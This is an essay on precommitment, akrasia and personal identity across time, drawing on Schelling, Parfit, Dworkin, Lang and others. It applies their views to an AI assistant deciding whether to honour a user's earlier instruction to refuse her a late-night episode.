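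There is also reason to be wary of what she expects to feel on Friday. By then the pleasure would be in the past and the tiredness in the present, so her judgement may be as lopsided as it was on Thursday, but in the opposite direction. Schelling had a similar worry about Captain Ahab, whose sailors hold him down while the blacksmith cauterises his leg. Schelling at first thought it decisive that, if he were Ahab, he would thank the sailors afterwards. He later decided that his thanks would not prove they had done right.

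Bratman's argument covers some plans that involve no temptation. He discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and cannot rank one above the other. If he decides to stay and then switches, each choice may reflect something he values, but he governs his life less well over time than if he had kept to his decision. Similarly, a user who can't choose between learning Spanish and the piano could learn neither if she switches every evening. An assistant that held her to one would help her, even though neither choice is a lapse.

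However, Bratman's argument supports helping the user keep her plan more than it supports enforcing it. In his view, Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully but does not govern himself, because the ropes prevent self-government while the Sirens sing. A refusal by the assistant at 11.30 p.m. works like the ropes, but if the assistant reminds her of Friday and she then chooses to go to bed, she has governed herself.

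### Resolve and rope

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can be "resolute". She adopts the best plan available and, without outside compulsion, carries it out because she adopted it, even though she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. McClennen wanted a theory of fair bargains between a person's selves at different times. Bratman replies that the earlier self will no longer be there to respond if the later self breaks the deal. An assistant could respond on the earlier self's behalf, but then the person would be relying on something other than her own resolve.

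Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* illustrates what people lose without resolve. Suppose someone needs to save small amounts throughout her youth to retire comfortably. At each point she would rather spend today's money and leave the saving to her later selves, since one contribution makes hardly any difference. All of her selves would rather they all saved than none did, but each has a reason not to save. The user's weeknights can work the same way, because no single episode ruins her sleep for the year.

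Andreou's arguments suggest that if people can rationally resolve to save and then do it, paying to restrict their options may be a "needlessly roundabout" solution. They would need commitment devices only when their resolve fails. But such failures are common, and Andreou thinks Ulysses contracts are especially suitable where many harmless-looking choices add up to a bad result. Andreou also points out that a person may sincerely want a device and keep putting off finding one. An assistant makes a device easier to set up, because the user can ask for it in one sentence.

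Elster had relied entirely on outside restrictions. On his definition, a person binds herself if she does something now that reduces her later options and is easier than making the right choice unaided when the time comes. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, tests this definition on a modern Ulysses walking home from the office to dinner with Penelope. He knows that his friends will call him into a bar on his route, the Sirens, and that he will then prefer to join them. Elster would have him take another street.

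Verbeek objects that the decision to go home then carries no weight of its own, because only the detour counts. Yet if Ulysses decided to go home and spent the evening in the bar, we would criticise him for being inconsistent. In Verbeek's view, the decision gives Ulysses a reason to walk past the bar. He made it because he had grounds to distrust the judgement he would make at the door, and those grounds still hold when he gets there. Critics call this "bootstrapping", since it lets people create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Verbeek accepts the charge but doubts that it is as damaging as they think.

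If Verbeek is right, the user has a reason to go to bed even if the assistant can't stop her watching, and the assistant helps by mentioning that reason. His account also explains why wanting the episode is not a reason for her to reconsider. She knew on Monday that she would want it, and allowed for that when she decided. She should reconsider a plan when something happens that she had not allowed for. Even then, Verbeek thinks, time pressure and the risk of a last-minute mistake can justify keeping to it.

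Verbeek also says when people should not try to bind their later selves. In one example, Mark, who is 11, finds girls "yucky" but expects to change his mind, as slightly older boys have. Verbeek says Mark should not resolve to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think his judgement will be clouded at 16. People who do expect clouded judgement should decide in advance, and add an outside restriction if they expect to break that decision. The user tried to add such a restriction on Monday, when she told her assistant to refuse her.

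### From a reminder to a refusal

The first chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, published online as *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), lists several ways people bind themselves. They remove options, make them more expensive, delay them, or avoid finding out about them. An assistant could help with the last of these before the user asks for anything, by not mentioning on a weeknight that a new episode is out. Once the user has asked, the assistant can respond in at least six ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

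| Means | What the assistant does at 11.30 p.m. | What it takes from the user | How she could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Repeats Monday's instruction, then starts the episode | Some of the pleasure | Ignore it |
| Question | Asks what has changed, then starts the episode | Effort and some privacy | Give a stock answer |
| Delay | Starts the episode at midnight | Time, and more sleep if she waits up | Open the streaming app |
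| Cost | Starts the episode and charges a fee she set on Monday | Money, even if she has a good reason to watch | Open the app, if the assistant can't see it |
| Notice | Starts the episode and tells a person she chose | Privacy | Choose a lenient friend, or open the app |
| Refusal | Does not start the episode | The assistant's help, or the episode itself if it has locked the television | Open the app, or use another device if the television is locked |

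A reminder works partly through guilt, which Thaler compares in his lecture to a tax on every bite. To stop the user from watching, guilt would have to reduce her enjoyment by more than 1.2 units. If it reduces it by only 1, she still values watching at 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, so she watches but enjoys it less. In Thaler and Shefrin's stricter model, the doer ignores Friday altogether, so guilt would have to cancel all 6 units of enjoyment.

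Reminders work better when the rule leaves no room for argument. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. This led to "tortured reasoning" on Thanksgiving afternoon and to many token sandwiches after skiing, eaten so that they would count as the meal. By this standard, "not after 11 p.m. on weeknights" is a better rule than "not too late."

The assistant can find out about a cancelled meeting by asking, and it can apply Bratman's test by asking her how she expects to feel on Friday. She may answer honestly that she'll regret it and still want the episode. Questions can also make the evening harder. Schelling thought the suspense of continually deciding was often worse than going without, and reported that addicts past the worst of withdrawal felt relief when they knew nothing was available. A flat refusal may therefore be easier on some users than a nightly discussion.

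Schelling showed how a delay can help by imagining a device that hurts a smoker when it detects nicotine, and that the smoker can switch off only with three hours' notice. If his resolve returns during those hours, he resets the timer. Schelling knew of people who kept a similar rule on their honour. They rarely gave notice, and when they did they almost always withdrew it before the time was up.

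The user's craving may not fade in half an hour. If pleasure half an hour away already feels like the future to her, she values a midnight start at −1.2 and will drop the request, provided that her answer at 11.30 is final. If the assistant asks again at midnight, the pleasure will be immediate and she will say yes.

The fee has to be large enough, which in the example means more than 2 if she pays on Friday. She must also believe that she will have to pay it. Schelling tried letting himself sleep late on condition that he gave up something he enjoyed later in the day. This worked only because, while sleepy, he believed his later self would have the fortitude to impose the penalty. If an assistant can take the payment automatically, the penalty no longer depends on the later self's fortitude.

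Notifying another person relies on shame, which is why Schelling recommended telling one's family before giving something up. Unlike a fee, a friend can listen to an explanation the next day and accept it. But the person notified may also have an interest in the outcome. A partner who wants a user in bed by eleven could press her to set the rule and to name him as the person the assistant tells.

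By Elster's definition, a refusal binds her only if the assistant can also lock the app. But having to find the remote control may be enough to stop her when she is half asleep. Trials of commitment devices can test how often such small obstacles work.

Someone who holds this view should let the user choose on Monday how the assistant will hold her to her plan. If she asked it to refuse, it breaks its word by reminding her and then starting the episode. If she asked only for a reminder, she hasn't authorized it to refuse.

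### When the planner is wrong

The person who makes a plan can be wrong about how it will feel to carry it out. As a boy, Schelling saw a film about Antarctica and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. In the night he woke up cold, cursed the boy who had taken the blanket away, and resolved to put it back the next evening. But at bedtime he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, so he left it off. He had made one plan while warm and another while cold, and he followed the first because he was warm when it was time to act. An assistant that held him to the bedtime plan would have favored the decision he made when he didn't feel the cold.

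Cases like this made Schelling suspicious of earlier resolutions more generally, since someone who resolves to run three miles before breakfast may be far-sighted or may have forgotten how unpleasant running is. Verbeek's account allows for this worry. He uses the philosopher Govert den Hartogh's comparison of an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. It is rational to follow a doctor who is better placed to judge, but not one who prescribes large quantities of cocaine for a cold. Likewise, Monday's decision loses its authority if the user was worse placed to judge on Monday than she is on Thursday.

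A plan can also come from anxiety. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision that prevents emotional ones. But the user may have been anxious when she wrote her rule, at seven in the morning after a terrible night. Schelling suggested that if people often made contracts in haste, the law could require them to ratify each one several times, with intervals between. The assistant could similarly ask her again on Tuesday afternoon and on Wednesday before treating the rule as binding. This would catch a rule she wrote because of one bad morning, but not one that came from worrying all week.

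Rigidity is a problem even for good plans. Schelling imagined a smoker who has arranged to pay a penalty whenever anyone sees him with a cigarette, and who then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. For contracts that let others confine a person, he proposed that somebody should check what the person is screaming about and continue the confinement if it is only cigarettes. An assistant could likewise check why the user wants to abandon her plan, and let her watch television if she needs to see an emergency broadcast.

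None of these safeguards helps if she has misjudged how much the late evenings mean to her. Suppose they are the only time she has to herself, and the episode is worth 9 to her, not 6. Even the planner's total is then 9 − 8 = +1, so the ban leaves her worse off every Thursday. If she said so at 11.30 p.m., it would look like temptation. She would do better to exempt an occasional Thursday in advance, compare the Fridays that follow, and decide at the weekend whether to keep the rule.

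## The view that earlier and later selves have separate claims

Schelling's two selves take turns within a single evening. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about selves that follow one another over a lifetime, as a person's memories, aims and character change. Someone who applied his account to the assistant would treat Monday's instruction and Thursday's request as claims from partly distinct people and ask how closely those people are connected. Over three days the connection is very close, so the account changes little about the episode, but it matters much more for an instruction an assistant has kept for twenty years.

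### What connects a person over time

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes psychological connectedness as consisting of what he calls direct links, which hold between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, and different expressions of a lasting character trait. Two stages of a life can share many of these links or few. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a particular day when she was twenty, so no memory connects her directly with that day. But if on every day in between she remembered the day before, there is continuity of memory.

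Most people assume that identity is something more than this, so that any future person must be either wholly them or someone else. Parfit disagrees, and compares people to nations. Once we know how the Norman Conquest changed England's population and political system, we don't need to ask the further question of whether the old nation ceased to exist. The woman of seventy is the same person as the woman of twenty, but Parfit thinks this is true only in the shallow sense in which a distant cousin is as much a relative as a parent. Where the connections are weak, he finds it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. He thinks this makes some moral conclusions more plausible, though none strictly follows from it.

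### The Russian and his wife

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, returns to a case from the earlier paper. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his "corrupted later self".

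In middle age he does ask, and tells her that he releases her from the promise. Parfit thinks she might reasonably believe that he can't. She made the promise to the young man she married. To her, that man is gone, much as if he had died, and no one else can release her from a promise to him.

Parfit needs the idea of a later self here because he accepts that the person who received a promise can normally waive it, whatever its content. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the person's judgement. If a friend has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging doesn't release you, because he is addicted. Extreme stress, pain and extraordinary temptation can also cloud judgement, and Parfit gives Odysseus (Ulysses) as an example.

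### Who could release the assistant

The assistant that agreed on Monday to refuse the user is in roughly the wife's position. By Parfit's normal rule, the user can release it from that agreement at 11.30 p.m. on Thursday, and her words "even if she asks" have no more force than the general's first order. The user can't plausibly have become a new self in three days. Parfit expects people to misuse talk of successive selves, and imagines a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, to which others could answer, "It was you."

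The remaining possibility is that the person's judgement is clouded. A good series is hardly an extraordinary temptation, although a gambler who asks for his savings at two in the morning may well be overcome by one. In both cases, this argument for refusing would depend on the person's state when he asks, so it would apply equally if he had only one self.

Suppose that at 25 the user tells her assistant to give a tenth of her income to charity every month, and to continue even if she becomes selfish and wants to stop. At 45 she wants to stop. If the assistant reasoned like the Russian's wife, it would go on paying, because only her 25-year-old self could release it and that self no longer exists, so nobody could change the instruction.

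In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that this reasoning undermines itself. The more separate we make the two selves, the less authority the earlier one has over the later. Parfit accepts that our promises can bind only ourselves. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away that self's land. In the same way, the user at 25 would be giving away somebody else's income.

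Beck also points out that the wife has had twenty years to change. Parfit says he remembers very little of his own life that long ago, so by his standard the woman who made the promise may no longer exist either. If so, her marriage vows no longer hold, and in any case they ended when her husband died, leaving her a widow. More seriously, both spouses keep some connections to their earlier selves, so she keeps some obligation and he keeps some power to release her. Beck thinks nobody can say whether these cancel out.

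An assistant would have an even weaker case for refusing. Over twenty years its maker would probably replace the model many times, and only a stored instruction and the company's promise to honour it would last. Parfit also explains the wife's refusal partly by her love for the young man, and a company can hardly claim that kind of loyalty to a customer's former self.

Parfit makes a more moderate claim that fits the charity case better. He thinks it plausible that a commitment weakens as a person becomes less connected to the self who made it. The assistant would then give the user's instruction a good deal of weight when she was 26 and much less when she was 45. This is nearly the opposite of what the young Russian wanted, since he meant his commitment to hold even if his ideals changed.

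### Caring less about a distant self

Parfit rejects the standard self-interest theory's claim that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. He thinks connectedness is one of the two relations that give us reason to care about our own futures (the other is continuity), so it can't be irrational to care less about a time when we will be less connected to our present selves. This discount is for weaker connections, whereas the curves economists use discount for delay.

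Parfit once defended the idea with a general principle, that any important relation may reasonably matter less when it is weaker. He later accepted the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that this begs the question against anyone who thinks connectedness is an exception. They can say that the connections in an ordinary life never become weak enough to justify caring less. Parfit calls that position indefensible, but he supports this largely by comparing connectedness to friendship, debt and complicity, which do seem to matter less when they are weaker. These comparisons need not persuade someone who thinks her relation to her own old age is unlike a friendship.

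Even if Parfit is right, the discount doesn't justify watching the episode on Thursday night. Suppose the user multiplies each gain or loss to a future self by her connectedness to that self, where 1 means full connection. At 11.30 p.m. the episode is worth 6 now and leads to a loss of 8 on Friday, so watching makes sense only if her connectedness to Friday's self is below 0.75. She would have to lose over a quarter of her memories, intentions and character overnight. Parfit himself says his discount will seldom apply to the near future, since we are almost as closely connected to ourselves next month as to ourselves tomorrow.

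The result is different over decades. Suppose the cost of 8 falls on her in forty years and her connectedness to that self is 0.5. The pleasure is then worth 6 − 4 = +2 to her, and this value is almost exactly the same on Monday as on Thursday, because three days barely change a gap of forty years. She would plan to neglect her old age and then neglect it, without reversing herself. Parfit's discount may excuse a steady lack of concern about the distant future, but a plan made on Monday and abandoned on Thursday needs another explanation, such as present bias.

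### Imprudence as a wrong to someone else

Parfit didn't entirely excuse such neglect. He describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. Parfit compares this attitude to the one the boy might have towards his friends' aged parents. If the boy's concern fades in proportion to his connectedness to his later self, we can't simply call him irrational. Parfit concludes that we should instead call his smoking morally wrong, because it would be wrong to impose the risk of an early and painful death on anybody else. He adds that, like future generations, "future selves have no vote".

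There are two ways to fit this into a moral theory. One can say that the boy increases total suffering, and that it is no excuse that the suffering will be his own. Or one can say that he has special obligations to his later self, as parents have to their children.

Either way, the argument for interfering becomes stronger. Most of us think that we may stop people from doing serious wrong to others, and Parfit thinks we should extend this to serious harm to a future self, even if it takes coercion. This would limit the right that people often claim to be foolish if they harm only themselves. Parfit still accepts the usual objections to interfering, that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it hard to know what is a mistake. He also says that his claim may not cover minor wrongs. One late night is surely minor, but a user who asks her assistant to empty her pension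 for a holiday comes closer to his example. Although this view weakens a user's old instructions, it would give the assistant a reason to object to that request even if she had never made a plan.

An assistant that weighed the selves' claims would still need a rule for weighing them. If it added up gains and losses, it would refuse the episode, because the tiredness outweighs the pleasure. But we don't usually let one person suffer whenever someone else gains slightly more. Parfit imagines imposing a hardship on a child for the sake of a larger benefit later. Most people think this would be unfair if the benefit went to a younger brother, but not if it went to the child as an adult. If the adult is a distant later self, that may seem unfair too. A 20-year-old whose assistant holds her to a miserable savings plan for the benefit of the 70-year-old she will become could object on the same grounds.

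Parfit saw that his view of personal identity could also support the opposite conclusion. If the boundaries between lives are less deep than we thought, fairness between people may matter less, and it may be right to simply add up benefits and harms. He thought this might be the stronger effect. Because his view can support either fairness between selves or simple addition, an assistant can't use it to choose between them.

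### Experiments on connection to the future self

In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, the psychologists Bartels and Rips tested whether people care less about future selves to whom they feel less connected, an idea they took from Parfit. In three of their five studies, they asked people to time events in the lives of characters who were about to change greatly. Participants preferred benefits to come before the change and burdens to come after it, as if the changed character were someone else.

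In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. They approached 141 students a week or two before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity hardly changes. All then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, with a chance of receiving what they chose. Students who had read that identity changes radically wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

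These students might simply have been unsure what they would want in a year, so Bartels and Urminsky ran a second experiment with 118 young adults. Half had to commit to one shop in advance, and half could choose the shop when the certificate became usable. People were more patient when they could choose later, but feeling disconnected made them less patient by about the same amount in both groups. If uncertainty about future tastes explained this effect, it would have been larger among those who had to commit.

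In a third experiment, all participants received the same mixed evidence about whether identity is stable. They then judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their own identity would stay the same for a year. Those asked about ten reasons expected more difficulty, and then felt less connected to their future selves than those asked about two. They were also willing to wait 1.8 months less for a laptop's price to fall, and treated money a year away as worth 48 per cent of its value, against 65 per cent in the other group.

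The experiments show that a feeling of connection can affect patience, but most of the variation between people had other causes. In the graduation study, the passage accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Bartels and Urminsky also distinguish the steady impatience they are trying to explain from present bias, so their results fit the calculation above. A stronger sense of connection might help the user save for retirement but do little about Thursday night.

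Evidence from people's existing attitudes is more mixed. Bartels and Urminsky report that Shane Frederick found in 2002 that people who felt less connected to their future selves did not discount more steeply. But in 2009, Hal Hershfield and colleagues found that people whose brain activity was similar when they thought about their present and future selves tended to discount delayed money less, and that people with more assets felt more similar to the person they would be in ten years. Wealth may also make people's lives more stable, though, and so lead them to expect less change in themselves.

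Hershfield later worked on ways to make the future self more vivid. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), a report of a trial that he co-wrote, summarises some of this research. People who saw realistic images of their aged selves in virtual reality became more willing to wait for money. In another study, bank customers who saw such images were 16 per cent more likely than a control group to pay into a retirement account.

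The trial replaced the picture with a conversation. Participants were aged 18 to 30. Those assigned to meet their future selves answered questions about their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph, which the system aged. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, then wrote a life story for each of them and chatted with them as their 60-year-old self for at least ten minutes. Of the 344 people in the final sample, 73 talked to their future selves, 103 talked to an ordinary chatbot, 76 only answered the life questions and 92 did none of these.

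Connection to the future self, which the researchers call "future self-continuity", rose by 0.42 on a seven-point scale among those who talked with their future selves. It rose by 0.22 among those who only answered the questions and by 0.06 among those who had the ordinary chatbot, and it did not change in the group that did nothing. About half of the gain may therefore have come from thinking about one's life, which doesn't require a chatbot. Anxiety fell by 0.68 after the conversation with the future self and rose by 0.21 in the group that did nothing. However, people did not become more likely to consider the future consequences of their actions, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone saved more or went to bed earlier.

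A largely overlapping team ran a follow-up, *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), with a newer model, Claude 4. It divided 92 people equally into four groups. Three groups had a future self that wrote, spoke in a clone of the participant's voice, or used that voice with a moving face, and the control group had a neutral voice. Overall connection to the future self rose 0.60 to 0.76 points more in the three future-self groups than in the control group, after adjusting for starting scores. Most of this increase came from imagining the future self more vividly and more positively. The future-self groups did not differ reliably from the control group in how similar people felt to that self, or in mood or hope.

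In the first trial, similarity had risen more than vividness, and similarity is the closest of the trials' measures to Parfit's connectedness. The follow-up had only 23 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the two trials together give better evidence that a chatbot can help people picture an older self than that it makes them feel they will be the same.

Using such a character to speak for the later self is also a problem because the character is based on the present self's hopes. The first system's instructions described the user at 60 as "successful" in the career they had hoped for, and based the character's memories on their present ambitions. The character did mention that life might turn out differently, but the young Russian would still have met an elderly socialist who was glad to have given away the land, not the landowner who wanted it back.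 If an assistant let such a character argue against the episode on Thursday, the character would mostly repeat the plan the user made on Monday.

### Korsgaard's reply

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard disagrees with Parfit about what unifies a person. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same subject of experience over time, but argues that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

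She starts with a single moment. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to your limbs, your body would try to do two things at once. You have only one body to act with, so you have to settle the conflict. When you deliberate, you choose between your desires for reasons you treat as your own, rather than waiting to see which desire is strongest.

The same is true over time, because most of what people care about takes time. A career or a friendship makes sense only for someone who expects to continue it. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She denies that an agent can be a "merely present self", since even a trivial action reaches some way into the future. On Thursday, for example, the user wants this episode because she has been following the story for weeks and wants to know how it continues.

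If Korsgaard is right, the assistant shouldn't judge between Monday's user and Thursday's, because they are the same person, and she is the one who will have to get up on Friday. The assistant can point out that her two instructions are incompatible, but she has to resolve the conflict.

Korsgaard doesn't say which way the user should resolve the conflict. Parfit compares a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison to a state, which citizens create by agreeing on how to make decisions and settle conflicts. A state can repeal its laws, but not every demand from a citizen repeals one. By analogy, the user needs a way to decide which of her statements count as changes to the plan.

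Korsgaard's reply also works better over a week than over a lifetime. The user's job, friends and sleep connect her Monday self to her Thursday self whether she likes it or not. The middle-aged Russian also has one body and one life, but he no longer identifies with the project he wanted to carry out when he was young. Korsgaard can say that he should make sense of his life as a whole, but he might do that either by keeping the promise or by deciding that it was a youthful mistake.

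### Instructions written before dementia

The sharpest conflicts between an earlier and a later self arise in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made famous the case of Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She read her mystery novel in no apparent order, painted the same picture every day, and struck the medical student who met her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, while she was well, she had signed an instruction to refuse life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In *Advance directives in dementia care*, Shelton and Geppert (2024) ask whether doctors should then withhold antibiotics if Margo caught a pneumonia they could easily treat.

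Dworkin thought they should follow the instruction, and he had already given his main reason in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He thought the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own values, including the part of life after they lose the ability to choose. He called this right "precedent autonomy". Others think we should respect a person's choices because she usually knows best what is good for her. Their view would give old instructions little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced.

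Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If an accident leaves the man deranged and he asks for blood, Dworkin would withhold it, because the man can no longer overrule his earlier decision. If the man is competent and simply finds that he wants to live, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if we were sure that he would be appalled by his choice the next day. On his view, the competent man's plea is a new exercise of autonomy that replaces the earlier one.

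Dworkin, the philosopher best known for defending earlier instructions, would therefore let the user watch her episode. He asks whether a person has the general ability to run her life by her own values, and one bad decision made when she is tired and tempted doesn't remove that ability. He thinks we must respect even the choices of smokers who would rather not smoke. Parfit is stricter about smoking, because he thinks addiction can cloud the judgement of someone who is otherwise competent. Schelling's surgical patient, who screams at the surgeons to stop, also fits Parfit's exception for clouded judgement more easily than Dworkin's rule.

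Dworkin's argument depends on Margo being the same person who signed the instruction, and he says many of his conclusions would fail if she were not. If dementia has replaced her with a new person, the instruction is one woman's order to let another die. A strong version of the separate-selves view would protect the later self in this case.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects to Dworkin's conclusion out of concern for the patient as she is now. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard an instruction to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that society has moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities, and that decisions made far in advance have shortcomings. Dworkin can reply that a life includes more than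 its last pleasant years, and that Margo cared how hers would end. But Margo can't now remember caring about that, and following her instruction would take away every pleasure she has left.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in 1999, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things even when they can no longer see their lives as a whole. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values helping others thinks she would be wrong to stop caring about it, and her self-respect depends on it. Jaworska thinks a patient who can still value things keeps a claim to autonomy, although she may need other people to work out how to act on her values. Jaworska therefore gives such a patient's present wishes more authority than Dworkin does, without treating every pleasure as decisive. Her view leaves Margo's case harder to settle, because someone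 can enjoy a novel without valuing it in this sense.

An assistant could face the same disagreement over money. Suppose the user, while well, tells it never to make large gifts from her account if she develops dementia, and years later she asks it to send her grandson a thousand pounds. Dworkin would have it refuse if she can no longer run her life by her own values. Dresser would ask how making or refusing the gift would affect her life now. On Jaworska's account, the assistant should first find out whether she still cares about helping him, and if she does, help her give him a sum she can afford.

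## The view that a plan stands until the user revises it with reasons

On this view, the assistant asks the user at 11.30 p.m. what has changed since Monday. If she says her morning meeting is off, the assistant starts the episode. If she says only that she wants to watch, it keeps to the plan, because she already knew on Monday that she would want to. Like Bratman, people who hold this view think a plan keeps some authority after it is made. They also think the user can end that authority on Thursday by giving a reason.

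### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses AI advisers that help people live by their own values. An adviser with a fixed creed, such as a Calvinist or utilitarian chatbot, appeals mainly to people who already share the creed, and it can't adapt as they change. A personalised adviser can adapt but has to decide when to do so, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. It can "drop anchor" and preserve the values a user started with, but always doing this would hold her to ideals she had outgrown. It can instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she states now, but if it always did so, it would accept every excuse.

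Lang imagines an adviser that uses interviews and personal data to build two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to become. It gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to the second. Suppose she is a lapsed vegetarian who has said she hopes to become one again, and she asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser suggests declining. She replies that it has described someone she doesn't want to be.

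Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her, perhaps because she only ever wanted to eat less meat. She may have changed her values. Or the adviser may be right about her, and she denies it out of weakness of will or because she doesn't know herself well. If she is honest and knows herself, her wording helps distinguish the first two, since "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change. But someone giving in to temptation can say either, and may even believe it.

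In another of Lang's examples, an aspiring utilitarian dislikes the advice he gets and concludes that utilitarianism asks too much of people. Many philosophers reject the theory for that reason, so he may have changed his view after proper thought, or he may be excusing himself. Lang is suspicious when someone moves from "I find this intolerably hard" to "this is too demanding", because living up to one's values often feels intolerable at the time.

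On Thursday, the user might say "I know, but I want to watch it anyway", in which case she and the assistant agree about what she planned and why. The Anchoring Problem arises if she instead says that she never meant the rule to cover a night like this, or that early nights no longer matter to her.

### Why the considered view comes first

Lang's account of weakness of will comes from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone with one day in a town may want both to hike and to hear an orchestra. Callard calls this conflict extrinsic because only the timetable stops the person from doing both. In an intrinsic conflict, the desires oppose each other directly. For example, a committed vegetarian thinks the taste of meat shouldn't count when she decides what to eat, but is still tempted by it. She can't decide by weighing taste against principle, because her principle gives taste no weight. On Callard's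 account, a weak-willed person has a dominant outlook, which she has thought through and endorses, but acts on a reason that belongs to a subordinate outlook.

Lang proposes that the adviser support the dominant outlook by default, because the user endorsed it after deliberating, it often has a long history in her life, and she wants to live up to it. But the default has to be open to challenge, because a subordinate outlook can be the beginning of a better one. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that backed his considered view would have told him to turn Jim in.

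Lang also infers that the adviser can rule out weakness of will when a conflict is extrinsic. This would be a mistake in the Thursday case. The user's conflict looks extrinsic, because she could sleep now and watch the series on Saturday, but a present-biased user still gives in. Lang could reply that the conflict is intrinsic after all, because by saying "even if she asks" the user excludes her craving from consideration, much as the vegetarian excludes taste. But then the assistant would be relying on her instruction, and Callard's distinction would add little.

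The philosopher Harry Frankfurt identified the wish a person stands behind differently. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. The user's instruction on Monday expressed a second-order desire about which of her Thursday desires should take priority. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) places such preferences in a layer of commitments and identity, above short-term wants and practical goals but below abstract values such as security.

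Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it needs some other source of authority. The user might also be content on Thursday with wanting the episode. Lang's default avoids this objection because it relies on the user's having deliberated. But the assistant can't see how much thought went into Monday's instruction. If deliberation is what gives the plan its authority, the assistant should ask for the user's reasons on Monday as well as on Thursday.

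### Reasoning with the user

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other explanations, and the adviser neither flatters the user nor decides for her. The adviser can compare her behaviour over long periods, while she knows what is happening in her life and how it feels. If the adviser doubts her account of herself, it has to say why.

Lang expects people to keep their values unless something has changed, and asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. The user has to justify the claim that her values have changed, but not show that the new ones are better. The adviser might ask the utilitarian what he felt when it suggested giving money away, or whether his beliefs had seemed too demanding before and he had lived up to them anyway. Feeling that he is betraying himself would suggest weakness of will, while feeling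 that the old ideal is foreign to him would suggest a real change. Neither feeling is conclusive, since Huck felt guilty too. If the answers don't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits to learn more.

By this standard, the user would need less justification for an exception on one Thursday than for scrapping the rule at 11.31 p.m. That seems sensible for any single night, but an assistant that asked for little justification each time could approve an exception every week, letting the habit she is trying to break continue. As in Andreou's example of saving for retirement, choices that each look harmless can add up to a bad result. The assistant would do better to count the exceptions and ask for more justification as they accumulate.

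Lang wants the adviser to hold the user to account without vetoing or coercing her. The adviser refuses only to revise its picture of her without good grounds. This is easy for an adviser that only talks, but an assistant has to either start the episode or not. It could start the episode and leave the rule in place for next week, so the user would need a reason only to change the rule. In practice, this would be nearly the same as serving the present request with a reminder. Or it could withhold the episode until she gives a reason, which would make this view more distinctive but goes further than Lang does.

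### A charter for the agent

Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a 2026 working paper from MIT, applies Schelling's egonomics to AI agents that act on people's behalf. Schrage worries that a perfectly loyal agent will serve the wrong self, whereas economists usually worry that an agent will pursue its own interests. Schrage argues that the agent can't be neutral, because everything it does helps one of the person's selves against another, and that it sides with whichever self is typing unless someone has arranged otherwise. In the paper's opening example, a finance chief approves seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight, and no record shows whether the decisions came from the self who set the quarter's priorities or an exhausted one who wanted to go to bed.

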